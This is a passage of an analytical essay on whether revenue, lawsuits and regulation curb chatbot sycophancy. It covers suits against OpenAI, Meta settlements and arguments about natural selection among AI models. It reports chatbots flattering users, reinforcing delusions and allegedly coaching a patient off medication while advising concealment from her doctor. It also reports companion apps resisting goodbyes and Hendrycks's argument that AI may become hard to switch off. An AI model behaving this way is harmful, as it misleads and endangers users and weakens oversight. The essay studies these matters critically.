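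Sycophancy could still be part of what buyers mean by poor reliability. An assistant that accepts a programmer's wrong diagnosis of a bug can waste hours. But sycophancy is one source of error among many, and a model that writes much better code could win customers even if it is more sycophantic. Less sycophantic models can also be unpopular. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions far less often than Sonnet 5 in tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, yet Mowshowitz says it is one of three Anthropic models that people disliked, though they may have disliked it for unrelated reasons.

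Fast growth would also hide such losses. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 percent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. For every $100 that a group of customers spent a year earlier, the group now spends about $900, even though some cut back or left. Suppose customers who accounted for 5 percent of the earlier spending left because of sycophancy. If they had stayed and increased their spending like the others, the figure would have been about 947 percent, but few managers would look for a problem when it is already 900 percent.

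Stronger evidence would be a contract that limits how often a model may accept a false premise, an insurer that charges more to cover a sycophantic model, or a supplier's records of why customers left. Complaints from programmers about assistants that agree too readily would show that users notice the problem, but these programmers often do not choose the supplier.

Anthropic's risk statements show it expects some harms from conversations to cost it money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports a warning that even the perception of manipulation could lead to lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and reputational damage. Anthropic also told investors that children who get around its age limit may be more vulnerable to overreliance. But the prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves if shareholders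 sue. The warnings reported here concern the public, courts and regulators, not business customers leaving over flattery.

The same filing gives a reason to doubt that business revenue frees a company from users' tastes. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's description of individual consumers as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude persuade their employers to adopt it. If flattery makes employees fond of a chatbot, it can help win the contract, because the manager who signs will hear their enthusiasm well before anyone finds the chatbot's errors.

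### Businesses that want charm

Some businesses buy models to talk to their own customers. PYMNTS reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced tools that let companies monitor customer engagement and deploy AI agents to handle prospective customers. A shop that uses such an agent wants sales, and any flattery is directed at its shoppers. El and Zou's sales experiment suggests that training an agent on shoppers' choices could increase sales. An agent that charms and misleads shoppers harms the shop only if they return the goods, complain or stop coming back.

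Customer service is different because agreeing with the customer can cost the business money. If an airline's chatbot wrongly tells an angry passenger that he is owed a refund, he is pleased but the airline may lose the fare. The airline would presumably want a chatbot that sounds sympathetic, does not give in and ends the conversation soon.

A companion app that rents its model from a larger developer is also a business customer. The developer could count the app's payments as business revenue, even though the app makes its money from users' emotional attachment. A high share of revenue from businesses therefore does not prove that those customers want correct work.

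### One model for everyone or a personality for each market

If most business buyers did demand frankness, consumers who used the same model would benefit too. Developers have a reason to sell one model to both markets because training is expensive, and a penalty for flattery during training would then affect replies in both. Early A/B tests of GPT-5 illustrate how widely such a change can reach, since sycophantic responses fell by similar amounts among free and paying users.

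A simple model shows how business revenue could restrain flattery through this channel. Let s be the percentage of a chatbot's arguments that support the user. Assume that business revenue is highest when s is 50 and consumer revenue when s is 65, and that losses in each market grow with the square of the distance from its preferred level. If b is the share of revenue that comes from businesses, a developer with a single model will choose s to minimize

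b(s − 50)² + (1 − b)(s − 65)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 50b + 65(1 − b), the average of the two preferred levels weighted by revenue. This puts s at 59 for OpenAI's early 2026 split (b = 0.4) and 53 for Anthropic's estimated split (b = 0.8). The preferred levels are invented, but the example shows how a developer could make its consumer chatbot franker even if no consumer asked for it.

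The formula assumes that managers choose the level with revenue in mind. If user ratings determine it instead, and nine in ten ratings come from consumers, the weights become 0.1 for businesses and 0.9 for consumers, and s rises to 63.5. Business customers then get a chatbot that flatters more than they would like. When both groups share a model, consumers' tastes can shape the chatbot businesses use just as easily as business demands can shape the one consumers use.

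Offering separate versions breaks the connection, since a developer could give businesses a chatbot at 50 and consumers one at 65, whatever the value of b. This need not take much work, as one extra instruction was enough to make Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot more sycophantic. Businesses that build their own products also use OpenAI's models through a separate interface, the API, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that the models behaved differently there than in ChatGPT. Still, strong training against flattery would probably have some effect in every version, whatever its system prompt.

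Developers can also sell different models for different work. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices and entering data. If businesses move their routine work to models like this, their complaints will reveal less about the model that consumers talk to.

### Does more business revenue go with less sycophancy?

Comparisons between companies give the idea little support so far. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well in the test by Nicholls and colleagues, although Anthropic depended much more on business customers than OpenAI did at the time. Models from the same company can also differ greatly, as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 do.

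Anthropic's own research is a possible counterexample. In *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations to see how often the chatbot could undermine people's judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. It concluded in January that the potential for this "appears to be increasing". Any increase may come from what people discuss with Claude rather than from how it answers, and a company that publishes such findings may look worse than one that does not. Still, relying on business customers evidently has not removed the problem.

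The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because both companies began working on sycophancy before they had the business revenue that is supposed to have motivated them. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and its revenue for all of 2023 was only $41 million. OpenAI made its large reduction with GPT-5 in August 2025, when consumers probably still supplied most of its revenue. Managers may have been preparing for customers they hoped to win, but OpenAI also had a more immediate reason in the public reaction to its April update.

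Other differences between the companies could explain any gap in sycophancy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. Its founders' views on safety could have led them both to train franker models and to prefer business customers. In that case, business revenue and frankness would be correlated without one causing the other.

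With so few companies, even a perfect pattern could easily be chance. If business revenue and sycophancy were unrelated, the company with more business revenue would still have the less sycophantic model in half of all two-company comparisons. With three companies, ranking them from most to least business revenue and from least to most sycophantic would give the same order one time in six. With four, it would happen one time in 24. Companies imitate each other, so each additional company adds less independent evidence than these odds assume.

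OpenAI's shift toward business revenue in 2026 allows a better test because researchers can compare the same company at different times. They could send identical messages to ChatGPT's free and Business tiers and repeat this with each new model. If business demand reduces sycophancy through a model that both tiers share, sycophancy should fall in both as the business share of revenue rises. If it falls only in the Business tier, OpenAI is probably serving the two markets separately. A gap that widens as advertising grows would suggest that the ads are part of the reason.

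## Lawsuits and regulation as a cost to the company

Business customers have not visibly punished companies for sycophancy, but courts and regulators can make a company pay for what its chatbot wrote to a single user, even if that user kept subscribing. By December 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits and suits by at least nine American states over harm ChatGPT allegedly caused. Many plaintiffs claim that the company designed the chatbot to be agreeable and to keep people talking.

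### How a conversation becomes a liability

Product liability law makes a company pay for injuries caused by defects in its product. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. A product's design can itself be the defect, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes "sycophantic design" as a design-defect claim. Plaintiffs argue that a system optimized to please and validate its users is likely to seriously harm some vulnerable ones.

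Consumer protection laws forbid companies from deceiving the public, for instance by calling a dangerous product safe. State attorneys general can enforce these laws without waiting for an injured person to sue, and can seek a penalty for each violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, jurors set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

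States can also sue over a public nuisance, or harm to something everyone shares, such as clean air. The judge in the New Mexico case compared Meta to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He held that Meta's platforms were a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this damages teenagers' health (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026). The usual remedy is to make the company pay to repair the harm.

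California makes it a crime to deliberately encourage a suicide. Four of the first eight coordinated suits against OpenAI allege negligence based on a violation of that law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Companies' defenses include the First Amendment and Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In social media cases, some judges have allowed claims about a platform's design while excluding claims about its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes an order of June 9, 2026, in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw.

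Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a social network. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts are about, but sycophancy consists of what the chatbot writes. Plaintiffs can call sycophancy design because it results from choices about reward signals, while the company can call it speech because the harm comes from words. Section 230 probably protects a chatbot company less than it protects a social network, since the company's own model writes the replies.

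OpenAI also argues that product liability law doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it covers only products and ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review reports that the judge in the Garcia case treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense's point of view, describes the question as open. The Garcia case settled before the court reached the merits.

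### The private suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

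That November, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked California's courts to handle their cases and the Raines' together. Five of the eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. The features they list include a memory that stores intimate details, a manner that imitates human empathy, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", and an insistence on continuing the conversation.

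On February 3, 2026, a judge granted the request to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered twelve, and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, while Adam's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. Coordination spares everyone from arguing the same points in several courts, but a family that sued early may have to wait for those that sued later.

By December 1, 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

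One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark ideas unprompted to deepen his engagement, and did not end the conversation when he became suicidal. By the father's account, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). Mathias died two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the suits now extend beyond that model. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed two more suits at the same time for adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic and who are now recovering.

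Conversations with one user can lead to several suits. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state suit was not a reason to dismiss the federal one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

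Other suits concern violence more than flattery. Survivors, victims' relatives and public bodies have filed 41 suits over a shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. They claim that OpenAI should have warned the police after its safety system flagged the attacker's account. OpenAI replied that the case had not met its threshold for notifying police. It also told the court that chatbot conversations are protected speech and that it has no duty to protect third parties, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas*, 2026). In three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). It again asked for a dismissal in November (Mathur-Ashton,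 *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). Losing these cases could cost OpenAI a great deal, but would mainly give it a reason to watch for violent users.

### OpenAI's own rules as evidence

On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI over their daughter's death. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, had stopped taking her seizure medication, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote her a 25-day schedule for coming off the drug, told her not to mention it at a doctor's appointment, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have shown that she was lowering her dose. They call this practicing medicine without a license, according to *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026).

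The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's published Model Spec. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents' lawyers therefore argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" and chose not to build it. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. OpenAI had not yet answered in court.

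The Raines had drawn a similar contrast with copyright fourteen months earlier. The argument helps plaintiffs because they usually have to show that a safer design was possible, and a company's own rules can help prove it. Its weakness is that medical advice is harder to filter than copyrighted material, which a filter can check against a known text. Medical advice ranges from reading out a drug label to planning a withdrawal. A fixed ban could also stop ChatGPT from giving useful answers to many of the 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask it about health each week.

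A company's internal records can be used against it in court. New Mexico built its case against Meta partly on internal documents and the testimony of former employees. In a suit against OpenAI, plaintiffs' lawyers would likely seek messages from the Slack channel where staff reportedly discussed HH's sycophancy before the April 2025 launch. If reviewers find a problem and their managers overrule them, the review can become evidence that the company knew about the problem.

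This might tempt companies to write vaguer rules and test less, but not testing also carries legal risk. The coordinated suits allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. The safest course is to test and act on the results, which gives a company's own reviewers more power over launches.

### The suits by states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its suit also names Altman and makes product liability and failure-to-warn claims. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company.

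The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, which earned users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states rely mainly on consumer protection law and also claim a public nuisance. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

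OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are compatible with the allegations. For example, if 99 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and 1 percent for five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

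The states' case focuses more on agreeableness than any earlier action against OpenAI. But the states also object to much else, including break-ins by OpenAI's agents at other companies, and some want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves. A large settlement might therefore be a poor measure of what the flattery itself cost the company.

### Rules aimed at the behavior

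Lawsuits respond to harm that has already happened, while regulators can set requirements in advance. American authorities' most direct response to sycophancy so far has been a letter without legal force. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, allow independent audits, notify users who had received harmful replies, and keep revenue goals out of safety decisions. They also warned that the outputs might break existing state laws.

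In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm. The orders were legally binding, but the commission issued them under its power to conduct studies, so they accused no company of breaking the law and required no change to any chatbot.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, imposes duties on companies that offer companion chatbots. The law defines these as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it can cover a general assistant, but it excludes bots that only do customer service. A company must make clear that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against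 sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards and other features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that part, so a chatbot can still flatter its users and comply with the law.

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 100,000 injured users each proved one violation, the company would owe at least $100 million. Such a total is unlikely because each user would have to prove an injury, and it is unclear whether any court has awarded damages under the law.

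China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, address attachment more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. Providers also had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave an emotional companion. That last rule would forbid many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye to American companion apps. It is too early to know how strictly regulators will enforce the rules.

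### From a design choice to a penalty

The suits against OpenAI mostly concern GPT-4o, and they have moved slowly compared with the company's updates.

| Date | Event | Months since GPT-4o's launch |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | 0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the flattering update | 11 |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues | 15 |
| February 2026 | A judge coordinates twelve cases, and OpenAI retires GPT-4o | 21 |
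| June 2026 | Florida sues | 25 |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | 29 |
| December 2026 | 33 coordinated suits are pending | 31 |

OpenAI released at least six versions after GPT-4o, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, before the eight states sued. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023 and settled about three years later, in August 2026. At that pace, any penalty from a settlement with OpenAI would come around the end of 2029, more than five years after GPT-4o's launch.

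User signals can change a model a great deal in that time. If the careful firm in the earlier example of two invented firms updated its model five times a year, with the same 10 percent advantage per update, its rate of sycophancy would rise from 20 to 51 percent over a three-year wait.

A lawsuit can affect a company long before it ends, because managers who expect a penalty can act before it arrives. OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. The company was also facing bad publicity and demands from regulators, so nobody can say how much of this work the lawsuits prompted.

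### What $18 billion and $942 million refer to

Reports on the states' suits against OpenAI cite two very different sums that Meta has been ordered or has agreed to pay. One, $942 million, comes from New Mexico's case alone, which went to trial. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties in March 2026, and the judge added $567 million in August to treat and prevent the harm. Meta has said it will appeal.

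Meta could pay up to $18 billion under its August settlement with nearly all the other states. Mekelburg reports in *Meta's $18 billion social media settlement* that the total includes $16.7 billion for 47 states, Washington, DC, and three territories, about $1 billion for Texas, and $459 million for older privacy claims. New Mexico and Florida are not part of the settlement, so the two sums do not overlap. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives a lower total, apparently because it leaves out the separate deal with Texas.

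Meta has unconditionally promised only $12.7 billion of the $18 billion it may pay, in installments over ten years. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube agree to comparable payments and if TikTok, YouTube and Snap adopt similar limits for teenagers. The deal still needed a judge's approval when *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) was published.

The settlement also restricts engagement directly. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide the number of likes on minors' posts, offer them a feed that does not use their personal data to choose content, and accept an independent auditor. The judge in New Mexico had ordered less. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he said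 Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He did order Meta to keep minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual conversations with its AI chatbots. States may therefore get more by negotiating with OpenAI than by winning in court.

If Meta's competitors accept similar terms, the default limit falls to one hour. The condition addresses the risk that a company restraining itself alone will lose users to others. OpenAI raised the same concern when it asked the states for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company".

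### Can such sums outweigh the gain from engagement?

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it takes in $942 million in less than two days. Paying the full $18 billion over ten years would take less than 1 percent of its revenue each year. The same sums would hurt OpenAI more. With revenue of about $10 billion a quarter, it would need nine days to take in $942 million, and paying $1.8 billion a year would take 4.5 percent of its revenue while it is still losing money.

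Whether a penalty deters a company depends on what the behavior earns. Suppose a company the size of OpenAI, with revenue of $40 billion a year, could raise it by 1 percent by making its chatbot more flattering. It would gain $400 million a year. If it kept the flattery for three years and valued money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today, the gain would be worth about $1 billion at the start. (More exactly, the calculation divides each year's sum by 1.1 for every year of waiting.)

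A penalty of $942 million at the end of the third year would be worth about $710 million at the start, so the company, with a gain of about $1 billion, would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay. A settlement of $18 billion, paid in ten equal yearly payments from the fourth year on, would be worth about $8.3 billion at the start, and a 12 percent chance of paying it would cancel the gain. These figures treat all the extra revenue as profit. If computing costs took half of it, the gain would be about $500 million, and a 70 percent chance of the smaller penalty would cancel it.

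In this example, the delay reduces the larger penalty but leaves it far from harmless. The company's estimate of its chances and the number of states that sue both matter more than the delay. New Mexico has about 2.1 million residents, so its award comes to roughly $440 per resident, while the other states' settlement comes to at most about $57 per resident. If every state won at New Mexico's rate, the total would be about $150 billion. A company that took that possibility seriously would have good reason to give up a 1 percent gain in revenue.

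No company has yet paid a comparable penalty for a chatbot's flattery. Meta's payments are for social media, and OpenAI could still win on First Amendment grounds or by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI's managers may therefore think the company is quite unlikely to pay anything like these sums.

### Flattery without an identifiable victim

The lawsuits concern deaths, psychosis, violence and children. Most flattery does less harm, and the person affected often never learns of the harm. In the experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the flattering chatbot were less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. If a friendship ends because of this, neither friend is likely to suspect the chatbot, and no court would award damages for the lack of an apology.

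Some courts also require a physical injury for product liability claims. Mondaq's defense-side article cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a December 2025 online gambling case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York law has this requirement. If courts applied that rule to chatbots, even a user who lost months to a delusion might have no claim.

Even losses that the law recognizes may be too small for individuals to sue over. If flattering advice cost 100 million people $2 each, the total harm would be $200 million, but no individual would have enough at stake to hire a lawyer. A class action could combine the claims, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that flattery caused each loss, and one person may have ignored a reply that another relied on.

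Consumer protection law fits such cases better because states can seek a penalty for every violation without adding up individual injuries. But they usually have to show that the company made a misleading statement. Newsroom America notes that the eight states' cases may depend on whether judges and juries believe that OpenAI told the truth about its product. A company that promises to reduce sycophancy and then fails takes a legal risk it could have avoided by never mentioning the subject.

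Legal pressure mainly affects the conversations most likely to lead to a lawsuit. A company can reduce its legal risk by detecting messages about suicide, delusions or medication and answering them more carefully, as OpenAI did when it tested switching sensitive conversations to a different model. That would protect some of the people at greatest risk, but it would not stop the AI from praising a spreadsheet that has the wrong tax formula.

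## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far the comparison with biology holds

In six of the eight cases below, the company changed its chatbot after the behavior began to threaten its reputation, money or legal standing. The changes took between a few days and 20 months, and several were partial or applied only to some users.

| Case | Signal that favored the behavior | Pressure against it | Time to respond | Outcome |
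|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o | Thumbs ratings and, by employees' account, daily return | Public ridicule | 3 days to the first fix, 5 to the rollback | Withdrawn |
| Milder flattery in earlier versions of GPT-4o | Choices between replies, daily use | Criticism that followed the April update | Over 3 months after the rollback | Much reduced in GPT-5 |
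| Attachment to GPT-4o | The same signals, over months of use | Reports of delusions, lawsuits (subscribers protested in its favor) | 6 months from first removal to retirement | Restored within days, later retired |
| Companion apps that resist a goodbye | Extra messages, as measured in an experiment | Little that concerned goodbyes | No clear response | Common in five of six apps audited |
| Erotic role-play in Replika | Subscriptions | Order from Italy's data regulator | Days | Removed, then restored for existing users within two months |
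| Long chats with minors on Character.AI | Time spent | Lawsuits, regulators, a Senate bill | 20 months after a user's death, 12 after the first suit | Closed to minors, open to adults |
| Romantic chats with minors on Meta's services | No public data | News reports | 5 months to suspend teenagers' access | Suspended for teenagers |
| Grok's jealous girlfriend, Ani | Rewards for continued chat | Child-safety groups, a federal inquiry | No withdrawal | Kept, and a male character added |

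### When pressure on the company prevailed

OpenAI could reverse the April update in days because a single screenshot was enough to show how absurd the praise was, and the company could restore the previous version. Users had also had no time to grow attached to the new version. By August, many had grown attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back in response to their protests. The longer a company leaves such a behavior in place, the more people will object when it is removed.

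The company acted on the April update although nobody had sued, so an identifiable victim may not be necessary. A victim mattered more at Character.AI, where conversations were private and looked from outside like heavy use of a popular app. The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death gave regulators and legislators a specific harm to respond to. It probably also influenced whom the company protected, since Setzer was 14 and the company excluded minors while keeping the same kind of chat for adults.

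Companies with a great deal to lose do not always give in. OpenAI and Meta gave in, at least in part, but xAI kept Ani. For a company to give in, its managers must also expect that keeping the behavior will do the company more harm than removing it.

Companies faced the least pressure when the behavior looked ordinary. In the experiments on companion apps, a chatbot that said it had "one more thing" to add kept people talking longest and did its maker no measurable harm. GPT-4o's milder flattery also drew less ridicule than the April version's and lasted much longer.

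Eight cases can only suggest which conditions matter. Visibility, a victim, a company with much to lose and an easy correction can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, so the table cannot separate their effects. The table also includes only behaviors that journalists, regulators or researchers noticed. It omits any flattering model that a company dropped before launch, or released without anyone recognizing the flattery.

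### Natural selection among AI models

For the comparison with biology to hold, ratings and reputation must conflict, and something like natural selection must act on both chatbots and the companies that make them. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that such selection acts on AI systems.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions. New models resemble earlier ones because developers modify old models, reuse their data and training methods, or imitate rivals. He calls this resemblance "retention" and points out that it does not require reproduction, just as an idea can pass between generations without anything like chromosomes. The pace of change depends on how quickly generations pass, so selection could alter AI much faster than it alters animals.

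Hendrycks saw sycophancy as a likely result. Developers reward a model for answers that people judge to be true, including answers that match people's mistakes. He also listed traits that help a model spread whether or not they help its users, such as seeming more useful than it is or being inconvenient to switch off. He warned that people who relied on AI for emotional needs would tend to resist its deactivation, even if it became dangerous in other ways. Two years later, GPT-4o's defenders showed a mild form of this resistance.

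Hendrycks concluded that competition would eventually favor selfish AI, meaning systems that spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. In his view, companies have some economic reasons to make models safer, but the desire for performance outweighs them, and rivals copy what sells, as they copied TikTok's addictive short videos. If he is right, the pressure on companies often favors the same AI behavior as the pressure in conversations.

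In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions. With many dogs, breeders favored obedience and killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated in this sense because developers decide which models to build, release and retire.

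Boudry accepts that selection can work in software. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls it a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures in any medium. He disagrees with Hendrycks about who does the selecting.

Domestication is a good analogy for sycophancy, but not a reassuring one. Boudry and Friederich stress that the result depends on what breeders want and that a domesticated animal can be dangerous. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears and fluffy fur because people find them cute. A company that selects chatbots for high ratings will likewise get whatever behavior people rate highly, including flattery. The argument is therefore more reassuring about AI that seeks power for itself than about AI that is too eager to please.

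Breeders also do not always know what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder deliberately pursues a trait, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and the breed gradually changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of August 2024 resembles unconscious selection because users preferred it for reasons the company could not specify.

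### Do companies form a population?

Companies fit the theory less well than models do. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) begins by describing reproduction as the production of a new individual, caused mainly by particular existing individuals of the same kind. This separates reproduction from growth, but the two can be hard to tell apart even in biology. Thousands of apparently separate aspen trees can be shoots from one root system, and some biologists would count the whole grove as a single individual that has grown. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits, it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have.

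Growth is also hard to tell from reproduction in chatbots. The millions of conversations that run on one set of weights resemble the trunks in an aspen grove, which share a root system, so a model that gains users has grown rather than reproduced. A new version trained from the old weights is closer to offspring. Boudry and Friederich, using Godfrey-Smith's framework, class empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. AI companies are also marginal cases, since companies mostly grow and rarely give rise to new ones.

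*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations that undergo natural selection in the full sense. In this kind of competition, one member's success comes at the expense of others. AI companies compete this way when a business moves its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. But both companies' revenue grew rapidly in 2026, and in an expanding market a company can keep growing even if its models put some customers off.

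Even if companies whose AI flatters users did grow more slowly, the cause might be individual conversations rather than the companies' reputations. Okasha calls such an effect a cross-level by-product, according to a review of his *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*. Contextual analysis would separate the two possible causes.

Suppose a careful company gives harmful flattery to 20 percent of its users and a flattering company gives it to 60 percent. At both companies, 80 percent of the harmed users and 90 percent of the others renew their subscriptions. The careful company then keeps 88 percent of its users and the flattering one keeps 84 percent. This gap is a by-product, because users with the same experience are equally likely to stay at either company. Now suppose the flattering company also gets a bad reputation, which lowers renewals by five points among all its users, to 79 percent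 overall. Contextual analysis would attribute four points of the new nine-point gap to the replies users got and five to the company's reputation. No AI company appears to have published the data needed for this calculation.

### Foresight, luck and imitation

Most of the restraint in the table came from managers who anticipated damage. That is policing inside a firm, so a critic could fairly object that selection between firms played no part in it.

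The best reply is that managers learn what to fear partly from what happens to other companies. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline and led to costly settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Other airlines could learn from this without going bankrupt. Selection between companies can therefore influence many more companies than it removes. However, some policing starts without such an example, as Anthropic's 2022 test for sycophancy probably did.

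With so few frontier companies, luck is also a problem. One dimension of Godfrey-Smith's framework is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Suppose flattery slows a company's growth by 2 percentage points a year, while unrelated events, such as a rival's popular image generator, typically move each company's growth up or down by 20 points. A frank company would outgrow an otherwise identical flattering one in about 53 percent of years. An observer would need roughly 800 such yearly comparisons to be reasonably sure of the difference.

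Luck has much less effect inside a company than between companies, because ratings from millions of conversations average it out. This difference supports Lewontin's expectation that selection on groups will usually be the weaker force. If so, competition between companies will rarely be enough to limit flattery, and limiting it will depend mainly on policing.

Companies also become more alike by copying one another. Boudry and Friederich compare this with horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between members of the same generation instead of from parent to offspring. They argue that natural selection weakens as lines of descent mix.

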